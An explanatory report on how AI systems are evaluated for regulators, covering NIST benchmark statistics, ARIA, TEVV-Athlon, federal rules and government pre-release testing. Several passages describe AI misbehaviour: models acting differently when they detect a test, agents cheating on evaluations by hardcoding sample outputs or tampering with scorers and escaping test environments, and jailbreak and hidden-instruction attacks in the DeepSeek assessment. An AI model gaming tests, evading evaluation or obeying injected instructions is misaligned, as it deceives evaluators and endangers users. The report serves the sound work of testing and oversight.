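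- The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. It turns a probability into a number that can take any value, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 1.4.
- *a*ⱼ is the capability of model *j*. Statisticians call it a fixed effect because the evaluator wants to know about these particular models.
- *d*ᵢ is the difficulty of question *i*. This is a random effect, since the questions stand for a larger population, and the model assumes that their difficulties follow a bell curve centred on zero.
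- σ is the spread of that curve. The larger it is, the more the questions differ in difficulty.

A model with a capability of 1.4 has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, 97% for an easy one with *d* = −2, and 35% for a hard one with *d* = 2. To get the model's generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages this probability over the bell curve of question difficulties. If σ is 2, the result is about 70%, which is below 80% because the hard questions lower the average more than the easy ones raise it.

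The method makes estimates more precise by pooling answers from many models to the same questions. Each answer adds information about how difficult a question is, which improves the estimate for every model. Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. They tested the models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from simple averaging but had narrower confidence intervals.

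Those narrower intervals depend on more assumptions. One assumption in the simple version above is that a question's difficulty is the same for every model. That would be false if one developer had trained its model on the question. Evaluators can test some of the assumptions against the data, and a failed test sometimes reveals a problem with the benchmark.

Chemistry was harder for the 22 models than physics or biology. The question writers had labeled the questions by difficulty, from hard undergraduate level to expert level, but these labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that people and language models may struggle with different things, or that the labels were wrong. Either way, it is risky to assume that a model that can answer the expert questions can be trusted with the undergraduate ones.

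The most useful result for a regulator is that an average score doesn't show how consistently models answer the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin questions, the models were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next, and their success varied more from question to question. On the fallacies, they were more likely to answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another.

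*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Tashev and colleagues, 2025) starts from NIST's risk management process and examines how benchmarks can mislead someone deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. Error bars address variance, but not the other problems it identifies, which are bias, poor coverage and people's limited ability to understand the evidence.

### Tests on data that nobody has published

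Contamination is much less of a concern in AITE because NIST keeps the data private. The programme begins with vision language models, which take in images as well as text, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

Organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. Data providers supply the datasets and tasks and learn how leading models perform on them. Model providers learn how their models compare with others on the same data. NIST treats both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

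The first three tasks are deliberately basic. Physicists still tune quantum dot devices largely by intuition and trial and error, and the quantum test covers one early step towards automating that work. In genomics, models help check the variants that go into reference datasets, which laboratories use to validate clinical tests. Control rooms often have more camera feeds than people can watch, and the public safety task addresses that problem. NIST plans to make each test harder as models improve.

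Few results are available so far. At launch, NIST had run only one model, an openly available system from autumn 2025, which it listed only as "Example Model 1" and without a score. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests that run automatically and are secure enough for operational government data. In the early phases, it will accept only a few tests, chosen partly by how easy they are to add.

Sector regulators may find it more useful to take part as data providers than to consult the leaderboard. An agency with thousands of real case files could find out how leading models handle them without publishing the files or building a laboratory, though the results would cover only those files. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST hopes that "some generalization of results" will be possible once there are many datasets, but only in some circumstances.

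### The international guidance

NIST's unfinished draft, AI 800-2, has already shaped advice well beyond the United States. In July 2026, a network of government AI institutes published its first best-practice document. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It used to have "AI Safety Institutes" in its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CAISI had hosted the members in San Diego the previous December, and NIST said in February that the preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the result as building on AI 800-2.

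The two documents mostly agree on method and differ mainly in scope. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It does not cover the interpretation of results, whereas NIST devotes a third of its draft to analysis and reporting. *Best Practice* also excludes agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how models tend to behave rather than what they can do.

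The network goes further than NIST's draft on capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the test measures what the model can really do. The danger is that an evaluator keeps adjusting until the score looks good on those particular questions, so the network recommends dividing the benchmark into three separate sets: two to five questions for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that the evaluator doesn't look at until the end. It says that failing to separate tuning from final testing is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

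This advice is sound, but following it makes scores less precise, as the statistics in AI 800-3 show. A quarter of GPQA-Diamond is about 50 questions, and a score of 80% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 11 points, twice the margin for the full set. The network says that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. For small benchmarks, though, an evaluator may have to choose between a biased score and a very imprecise one.

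When an answer has no single correct form, evaluators often use a second language model to grade it. The network wants them to check a representative sample of that model's grades against human ones. It also notes that evaluators may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score. A regulator who cares whether advice is tactful or complete should probably be suspicious of a benchmark with only multiple-choice questions.

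Other problems are harder to spot from a score. A company that hosts a model may serve a compressed version that performs worse than the original, and the evaluator may not know. Models sometimes behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators can check a model's reasoning for mentions of a test, but the model may detect one without mentioning it.

### Accuracy without reliability

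In their comment on the draft of AI 800-2, researchers at Princeton University accept its structure but criticize its stated focus on capabilities. NIST says in the draft that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The researchers reply that NIST's own Risk Management Framework treats reliability as part of the foundation for every other form of trustworthiness. The framework defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

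They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, in more than 500 benchmark runs, and applied twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent does the same thing each time | They ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, the steps taken and the resources used |
| Robustness | Whether it copes when conditions change | They caused software faults, rearranged data and reworded the instructions |
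| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its results | They asked for its confidence and compared that with what happened |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | They had a language model check transcripts against a list of constraints and rate each violation |

Accuracy rose steadily from the models of early 2024 to those of late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped well with broken software connections but failed when someone reworded the same request. Most could not tell which tasks they would complete and which they would get wrong, so a firm could not rely on them to ask for help. On τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

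The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks. Their comparison over time included no models released in 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since. They also found that some of τ-bench's answer keys were wrong, so an agent that was rightly confident on those tasks looked overconfident. When the researchers used only verified tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

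The argument about consistency does not depend on how good the latest models are. Suppose two agents each process 70% of refund requests correctly. The first fails on every refund in a foreign currency, which make up 30% of requests, and gets everything else right. The second fails on a random 30%. A company can send foreign-currency refunds to its staff and let the first agent handle the rest, but it can't do the same with the second because that agent's failures don't fall into an identifiable group. Restricting the operating conditions can therefore make only the first agent safe to use, even though both have the same benchmark score.

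The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and there is a good case for that view. With 990 attempts on the imaginary model from the earlier table, running 198 questions five times each gives a margin of 4.8 points on generalized accuracy, whereas running 990 different questions once each gives about 2.5. New questions therefore give the better estimate of average accuracy, but a tester needs repeated runs to find out whether a system is dependable on any one question.

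Princeton's proposal would also tie claims to the kind of use. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be suitable only if a person checks its work. NIST already allows for some of this in its draft, noting that high-stakes assessments may focus on the worst case instead of the average, and that differences in prompt format or task environment can shift results in ways the statistical analysis doesn't capture.

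### What a general test can miss

Eighteen civil society groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), sent NIST a different objection in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). EPIC (2026) summarises their main concern as too little guidance on testing for discrimination.

The alliance had tried out the draft by asking several language models to recommend homes to potential buyers and checking for racial steering, which means directing people of different races to different neighbourhoods. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in the first part of the draft, where the evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator who never thinks of steering can follow every later practice correctly and still miss it. Existing benchmarks were little help because their designers had not built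 them to detect the kinds of discrimination that housing law covers.

During the exercise, staff who read the raw data also found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scorer had missed. The alliance also warns that a company can withdraw the model that acts as judge, which breaks the test. This is a serious problem for anyone comparing scores from different years. The letter gives no figures on how biased the models were, so it is evidence about the method but not about the size of the harm.

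The groups ask NIST to support public benchmarks for housing, lending, employment, healthcare and other sensitive fields, with results broken down by protected group. They also want NIST to require monitoring after deployment and, in fields that civil rights law covers, tests for discrimination. NIST could develop the benchmarks, and AITE might suit some of the data, but the agencies that enforce housing and lending law would be better placed to require such tests.

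### What a regulator could conclude

A hypothetical insurer wants a chatbot to tell customers whether their policies cover a loss. The insurer receives 100,000 such questions a year. It picks 600 at random from last year's, has experienced claims staff write the correct answers, keeps the questions and answers from the model's developer, and asks the chatbot each question once. The chatbot gets 552 right, or 92%.

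This test is much better than most because its questions are a random sample of the population that matters. The state insurance regulator can therefore conclude that this version of the chatbot, with these settings, would have answered between about 90% and 94% of last year's questions correctly. If the insurer's call centre staff took the same test, the regulator could also compare their score with the chatbot's, and the chatbot's might well be higher.

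The regulator should worry most about the chatbot telling a customer that a covered loss is not covered, because that customer may never file a claim. Even if none of the 600 answers contained this error, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as 0.5%, or 500 people a year. An average over a few hundred questions is a poor way to detect rare, serious failures or to measure accuracy for small groups. If 30 of the questions were in Spanish and the chatbot got 24 of them right, its accuracy in Spanish could be anywhere from about 66% to 94%.

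The test also doesn't cover some conditions of actual use. Customers ask follow-up questions, argue and leave things out. A hurricane would quickly change the mix of questions, and the developer might replace the model the week after. The regulator also can't tell from the score whether people would check a wrong answer or act on it. The federal government faces the same problem when it buys AI systems. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, has arranged for CAISI to help it select and interpret benchmarks and to carry out "hands-on testing within real federal workflows".

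The regulator could let the chatbot confirm on its own that a loss is covered, on the condition that a member of staff reviews every answer that says a loss isn't covered. If a quarter of the 600 answers said that, the insurer would need enough staff to review about 70 a day.

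## Testing applications in use: ARIA and the TEVV-Athlon draft

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, announced in June 2024, tests whole applications with people using them. Benchmarks leave out the people who will argue with a product, misread it or try to trick it. An application here is a finished product, such as a chatbot, including any instructions and filters its maker has added to the language model.

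Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report. NIST gave them three everyday tasks, each a stand-in for something more serious:

| Scenario | What the application should do | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
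| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that fit the user's diet and preferences | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Help to plan a trip | False information, stated confidently |

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In "model testing" it sent them a fixed script of three prompts about the sitcom *Friends*, eight about a barbecue and five about a trip to Baltimore. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its guardrails, the rules about what it may and may not reveal. An application also breaks these rules if it is too cautious, so a TV application fails if it refuses to name an actor's other shows. In field testing, people used the application for their own purposes until they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire that asked, for example, how likely they were to cook the meal.

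Seven annotators then labelled the 508 dialogues. Four of them answered the questions about risk, including whether the application had violated a guardrail. On that question, NIST (2025) reports 185 yeses, 445 noes and 111 answers of "unable to determine". A second set of answers, which NIST calls calibrated, had 49 yeses and 218 noes. Yeses make up 29% of the clear answers in the first set and 18% in the second. The two sets may cover different dialogues, so the gap doesn't measure how far the annotators disagreed. But people evidently find it hard to judge whether a chatbot has given away a sitcom's plot, and it could be harder to judge whether one has leaked a trade secret.

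### A score in the form of a tree

NIST combines the labels and questionnaires in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). It defines contextual robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of real settings. The index is a tree of scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The bottom level contains the answers to individual questions. The next level has one score for the annotators and one for the testers, the level above that has a score for each kind of testing, and the top level is a single score for the risk. NIST planned trees for all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its Risk Management Framework, but the pilot covered only validity and reliability. *Branching Out* (2025) formally defines such trees and provides open-source code.

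NIST published three examples:

| | Pathfinder (application A) | TV Spoilers (application B) | Meal Planner (application C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each one is a different application doing a different task. Within a column, the overall score is always the worst of the three above it. The meal planner's scores work out like this:

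fixed prompts = (9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 ≈ 6.30

red teaming = (3.74 + 3.05) / 2 ≈ 3.39

field testing = (3.56 + 2.03) / 2 ≈ 2.80

overall = the largest of the three = 6.30

The first line is the average of annotators' answers to five questions about the scripted dialogues. In the next two lines, the first number comes from annotators and the second from the people who used the application.

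The meal planner did worst in the tests that used a script instead of live users. Differences in the questions annotators answered can't explain this, because on the five questions common to all three kinds of testing, the averages are still 6.30, 3.41 and 2.84. The difficulty of the script is a likelier explanation. It starts with a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, then adds that they should be vegetarian, under $50, safe for someone with a nut allergy, "the more raw, the better", and suitable for a coeliac patient, and ends with a complaint that there is no cheese. Field testers chose their own meals and probably asked for easier ones.

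Taking the worst score is a cautious rule that stops two good results from hiding a bad one. A plain average would have given the meal planner 4.16. But under this rule, eight scripted prompts decide the overall score, and the application could do much worse under red teaming without changing it. The rule also tends to exaggerate risk in small tests, because chance has often pushed up the highest of three noisy scores.

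The TV example's overall score comes from field testing, where the testers' own ratings contributed a 5.00. Yet the risk score was 0.0 on whether the application had revealed spoilers, and a low 1.67 on accuracy. The testers were lukewarm about how helpful, complete and satisfying the information was, and each of those three questions scored 5.00. The published numbers fit a median at this step, and the median of the five scores is 5.00. With an average instead, the overall score would have been 3.55, and red teaming would have been the worst of the three testing levels.

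The test is a proxy for leaks, but the application got its overall score largely for being unhelpful. This is defensible if validity means meeting the needs of the intended use, since a chatbot that reveals nothing is useless. NIST also treats the whole tree as the result, and the tree shows where the 4.29 came from. But someone who sees only the top number could easily conclude that the application leaks.

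### From a sitcom to a hospital

Using proxies lets a red team try to extract the ending of *Friends* without harming anyone, and lets NIST share the dialogues with participants, which would be much harder with patients' records. ARIA's then lead told the military communications association AFCEA that the programme designs its scenarios around proxies, in "controlled but realistic conditions". It is difficult, however, to use results from a proxy to judge what a regulator cares about.

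The ending of *Friends* is in a language model's training data, so the TV test measures whether an application can withhold information that its model could reveal. A hospital can avoid much of that problem by never giving the chatbot access to other patients' records. The chatbot's safety there may therefore depend more on the hospital's access controls than on its TV score.

The meal planner is a weaker proxy. An application fails that test by ignoring something the user has said, such as a nut allergy, but a lender's chatbot could follow every instruction and still offer worse terms to people from certain neighbourhoods. Pathfinder is the closest of the three to its target, since inventing a landmark and inventing a drug interaction are the same kind of error. But a model's error rate on Baltimore's attractions is weak evidence of its error rate on drugs.

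To support this step, evaluators would run the same applications in both settings and check whether those that do badly on the stand-in also do badly at the real task. The pilot had no hospital or bank scenario. Seven applications would also be too few, since a correlation of 0.8 among seven is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true correlation from about 0.12 to 0.97.

NIST said in its evaluation plan that the pilot would have significantly fewer test runs, red-team sessions and field testers than the first full evaluation. It decided which questions counted towards validity only after testing had ended, and wants to build that step into the design in future. It is still working out how to measure the uncertainty in a CoRIx score and how to weight the questions. The *ARIA Program Overview* says the programme is not designed for "operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes",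 so CoRIx scores are not meant to serve as a regulator's pass mark.

### TEVV-Athlon: build your own test

In August 2026 NIST took a different approach and published a draft method that organisations can use to design tests for themselves. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces the draft, AI 200-2, whose name combines "TEVV" with "decathlon" or something like it. The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists:

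1. Articulate and organise: the organisation states what it needs to know.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and how.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the tests.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it works out what the results mean for its decision.

The finished assessment is called a TEVV-Athlon. It uses "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST's draft includes a constructed example, but a simpler hypothetical one is a veterinary practice that wants a chatbot to answer messages at night and tell owners whether to bring their animal in at once. One Event might be a set of messages in which actors describe invented emergencies. Another might be a two-week trial in which the chatbot's advice goes to a nurse instead of the owner. The Tools could include a scoring form for the vets and a questionnaire for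 owners, and the Blocks could cover missed emergencies, needless night visits and advice that owners misunderstood.

The practice needs more than one Block because a measure can stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. Marks says NIST discusses this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in the draft. If the practice paid its supplier only for a low rate of missed emergencies, the supplier could set the chatbot to tell everyone to come in.

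Marks, a risk consultant, likes the absence of a standard list of tests. He has seen organisations become very good at proving they completed an assessment without proving they assessed the right risk. Before relying on an evaluation, he would ask what it left untested. His argument is strongest for a firm that wants to know whether a product works. A regulator also has to deal with firms that don't, and under this method the firm that wants to use the product also chooses the Events. Two firms could assess the same chatbot, both follow the method and reach opposite conclusions. A regulator who wanted to rely on the method would probably have to prescribe at least some of the Blocks.

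NIST took comments until 6 October and said it might release them, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

### A standard for every sector

NIST's outline for an international standard on TEVV, the source of the earlier definitions of verification and validation, is part of its Zero Drafts project. A zero draft is a thorough proposal that NIST writes before a standards committee starts work. In the slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, the NIST official in charge, gives two reasons for the project: people want some AI standards as soon as possible, and they want a wider range of experts involved in writing them.

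NIST publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a full draft and revises it. It then submits the draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and SC 42 accepts it, the usual negotiations begin. From then on, NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor, and it doesn't plan to maintain the document.

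The project has not been quick so far. NIST released the TEVV outline in July 2025. A year later, it still listed only the outline, although it had published a full draft on another topic, the public documentation of models and datasets. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) describes that draft as the first document to come out of the project.

NIST is keeping the TEVV standard independent of sector, partly because SC 42 writes standards that apply across sectors. NIST also thinks AI systems and their settings vary too much, and methods are changing too fast, for a standard to prescribe particular tests. It plans to offer a framework instead, with an appendix of worked examples in which the legal and regulatory environment is one of the variables.

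The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for sector-specific examples and references, and suggested MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP ML Top 10. Both catalogue attacks on AI and machine learning systems in general, so they would not help much with problems specific to a bank or a clinic. The Chamber also wanted adversarial testing moved from an appendix into the core of the standard.

In *ACR Comments to NIST on Proposed AI Standard* (2025), the American College of Radiology pointed out that people in healthcare, including regulators, may say "validation" where NIST would say "evaluation". A hospital that reads "validated" in a supplier's report could therefore wrongly think that someone had checked the product for its own intended use. The college accepted that an international standard would cite only ISO documents, but said that any American healthcare version would have to account for FDA regulations.

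The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) contains the best argument about how far a general standard can go. The forum, a group supported by developers of advanced AI, compares a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays with a general-purpose model. The X-ray program takes one kind of input and gives one kind of output, and its risks are well understood, so a tester knows roughly what to require. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. The forum wants separate guidance for general-purpose AI, and adds that some risks depend on context and can only be tested meaningfully in the finished application. If so, testing a model once at the developer's premises can't replace testing it in each place that uses it, however good the standard is.

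### When the government is the customer

Federal agencies have to do that second round of testing themselves, because they are the ones using the product. CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), signed in March 2026, covers USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and buy AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools agencies can use to measure performance afterwards.

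At about the same time, GSA was circulating a draft contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate suppliers' systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". FedScoop asked GSA about the scoring rubric and whether it would publish the results, but GSA didn't answer. The agreement commits CAISI to supplying methods, but the agencies still decide what to adopt.

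Their duties come from OMB's memorandum M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB counts a use of AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, safety, or access to things like housing, credit and jobs. For these uses an agency must:

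- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
- write an impact assessment, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review it
- monitor the system for harm and for changes in the system or its surroundings
- train and assess the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal
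- take feedback from users and the public.

An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model still has to test it. The agency can query the system and record the answers, or send test data to the supplier and get the results back. The second option is weaker because the supplier sees the test data.

OMB sets no accuracy figure, leaving each agency to measure performance and choose the pass mark. A named official must sign to accept the risk, and the agency must safely stop any use that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.

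Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. Results were mixed, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed uses, including help reviewing colonoscopies and breast exams, and withdrew or retired four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them. Five departments, including NIST's parent department, Commerce, had neither published an update nor answered FedScoop's questions.

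Reclassification matters more than waivers, which hardly anyone has used. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) encouraged agencies to use more AI in hiring and told them that many such uses don't count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* lists résumé screening as one such use, provided that the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record. OPM reasons that the AI's output is then no longer a principal basis for the decision.

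That reading fits OMB's definition, and a full impact assessment would be unreasonable for software that drafts a job advertisement. Résumé screening is different because an official may read only the files the software ranks highest. If 400 people apply and the official carefully reads the top 30, the software has in effect rejected the other 370. The exemption depends on human review working, but it also removes the duties to test the system and assess its operators, which are how an agency would find out whether the review works. British police similarly relied on human review of face matches until inspectors found that many officers did not understand how strong the evidence from a match was.

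### After deployment

OMB imposed its monitoring duty before the methods for carrying it out were well developed. In March 2026 NIST's centre published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the problem based on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Everyone agreed that monitoring was necessary, but best practices, validated methods and even common terms were only beginning to emerge. Participants repeatedly asked for guidance, which the report doesn't provide.

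Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, and the veterinary chatbot would need something under each:

| Category | What the practice might check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the chatbot still recognises emergencies after the supplier updates the model |
| Operations | Whether it answers at 3 a.m. on a public holiday |
| Human factors | Whether owners understand the advice and follow it |
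| Security | Whether someone can trick it into giving out doses of sedatives |
| Compliance | Whether its advice stays within veterinary law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether animals and their owners are better off for having it |

Testing before release can't cover these because it takes place in controlled conditions. After release, the information is often hard to get. Developers, cloud companies and users each hold part of the record, and Rao and colleagues found that they share too little about data, components and incidents. There is also no settled answer on who should monitor, how often, or how much of the work to automate.

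The veterinary practice would quickly hear about false alarms, because owners would bring in healthy animals at night, but it might never hear about a missed emergency if the owner went to another vet. Suppose it gets 300 messages a month, six of them about real emergencies, and an update cuts the chatbot's detection rate from 95% to 85%. The expected number of misses rises from about one every three months to nearly one a month. Even with complete records, the practice would need most of a year to distinguish that increase from chance, and the supplier might well have updated the model again by then.

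## Advanced models and agents: government testing before release

The most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. These risks are not confined to one sector. The agencies that regulate medical devices and cars, for example, have no say over a request for a model to find a way into a water company's computers. In the United States, NIST's testing centre (called CAISI until autumn 2026 and CAISSI since) measures some of these risks before a developer releases a model. The centre needs the developer's consent to test a model, and it has not published a pass mark.

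### What developers agree to

The centre signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to fit the White House's AI Action Plan and instructions from the Commerce Secretary. Government evaluators can now test the companies' models before and after release, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). By the May announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

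Developers often give the centre a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The released version will normally refuse to write malware, so its test results reflect these refusals as well as the model's ability. For example, if a model completes 40 of 100 practice attacks without safeguards and two with them, the second result is the better guide to what an ordinary customer could do with it. The first matters if someone steals the model or finds a way round the safeguards. A decision about release therefore needs both results and an estimate of how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

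The centre leads the unclassified tests, which NIST says focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Edwards reports that the new agreements also support testing in classified settings, where experts from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Those agencies know things about weapons and attacks that a measurement laboratory doesn't, but tests that use this knowledge are harder to publish.

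A developer does not want to hand over its model for testing, and the agency may not want to reveal its test questions. In March 2026 the centre began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate a system while keeping the data private.

### Chinese models

The centre doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight. The centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

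In an earlier assessment, published in September 2025, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which it had built itself. The benchmarks covered performance, cost, security and political censorship. In one security test, the evaluators sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In another test, the evaluators hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read while working. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models.

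The second result is useful to a company choosing a model for an agent that reads customers' email, because any customer could hide an instruction in a message. The first is harder to interpret because it measures how often the model complied but not whether its answers would have helped a criminal. It also matters less for a downloaded model, since a user with some skill can remove the safeguards.

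These assessments also have a political side. The centre's tasks include evaluating "adversary" systems and the state of international competition in AI, helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, and guarding against what it considers unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. A laboratory can measure a rival's product fairly while its government promotes the domestic one, but readers have more reason to want the data and methods needed to repeat the tests. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat them on an open-weight model, but outsiders can't do so on an unreleased American model.

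### Passing a test without doing the task

An agent works through many steps, but a test usually checks only the end result, so the agent can pass without doing what the tester intended. NIST's centre has published a research note on this problem, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

An agent can cheat on a test in two broad ways. It can find the answer instead of working it out, for instance by searching the web for someone else's solution, or it can satisfy the scoring program without solving the problem. For example, suppose an agent has to repair an invoicing program, and the scorer tests the repair by running ten sample invoices through it. An agent that can see the samples could write the ten correct totals into the program. It would score 100%, but the program would still get other invoices wrong.

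Keeping the test data secret, as NIST does in AITE, doesn't stop an agent from tampering with a scoring program it can reach. To prevent that, testers have to keep the program out of the agent's reach, run extra checks the agent never sees, and read the record of what it did, which is slow when the agent has worked for hours.

Finding a cheat leaves the evaluator with a choice about how to count it. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and reviewers discover that it cheated on nine of them, there are three defensible scores:

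| Treatment of the nine tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave them as passes | 60% |
| Count them as failures | 51% |
| Drop them from the test | 51 of 91, or 56% |

The 51% figure may underestimate the agent's skill, because the agent might have solved some of the nine honestly if the shortcut had not been there. But 51% is probably the right figure for a firm that wants to know how often the agent will do the job properly, because real workplaces have shortcuts too.

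What counts as cheating also depends on the purpose of the test. If the test measures whether a model can discover attacks by itself, searching the web for a published attack spoils it. But a criminal would search the web too, so cutting off internet access could make the agent look less dangerous than it is. An evaluator has to decide beforehand which ability the test should measure, and say so when reporting the score.

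### Standards for agents

The centre launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three strands of work: supporting industry-led standards, supporting open protocols that let agents and other software communicate, and researching agents' security and identity. NIST began with a request for information on security and a concept paper on identity and authorisation. It planned listening sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors.

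Identity and authorisation directly affect the conditions for using an agent. If an assistant has its user's email password, it can do anything with the account that the user can. A standard way of granting narrower powers would let the user allow it to read the calendar and draft replies but not send them. The software would enforce this limit, so nobody would have to rely on the agent to follow an instruction. A bank or clinic could also check whether an agent had the authority to make a payment or ask for a record.

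The initiative has so far produced more consultations and plans than finished standards. NIST's separate work on incident response may cover agents sooner. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST plans to update its main guide to handling computer security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover attacks on AI systems. A possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, which can cause harm even when nobody has hacked the system. NIST also wants to convene a group of organisations that build and test highly capable agents to discuss how to monitor and contain them.

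Participants warned that an agent's failure may happen faster than people can react, which is a serious problem for any regulator that requires human supervision as a condition of use. A supervisor who needs five minutes to read an alert offers little protection against an agent that can delete a database in ten seconds, and evaluating the agent alone would not reveal this problem.

The road map also provides for voluntary principles on agents that go beyond their assigned task during training or testing. NIST's news items have since included a document on incidents in training and evaluation. An agent that breaks out of its test environment to look for the answers has cheated on the test and also caused an incident, so the evaluator may need a security team as well as a statistician.

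### Measuring uplift

Evaluators try to measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do, because a high score on a test of biology or hacking doesn't establish that the model makes anyone more dangerous. People may already have access to the same help elsewhere, or may fail despite good advice. The usual method is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare the results.

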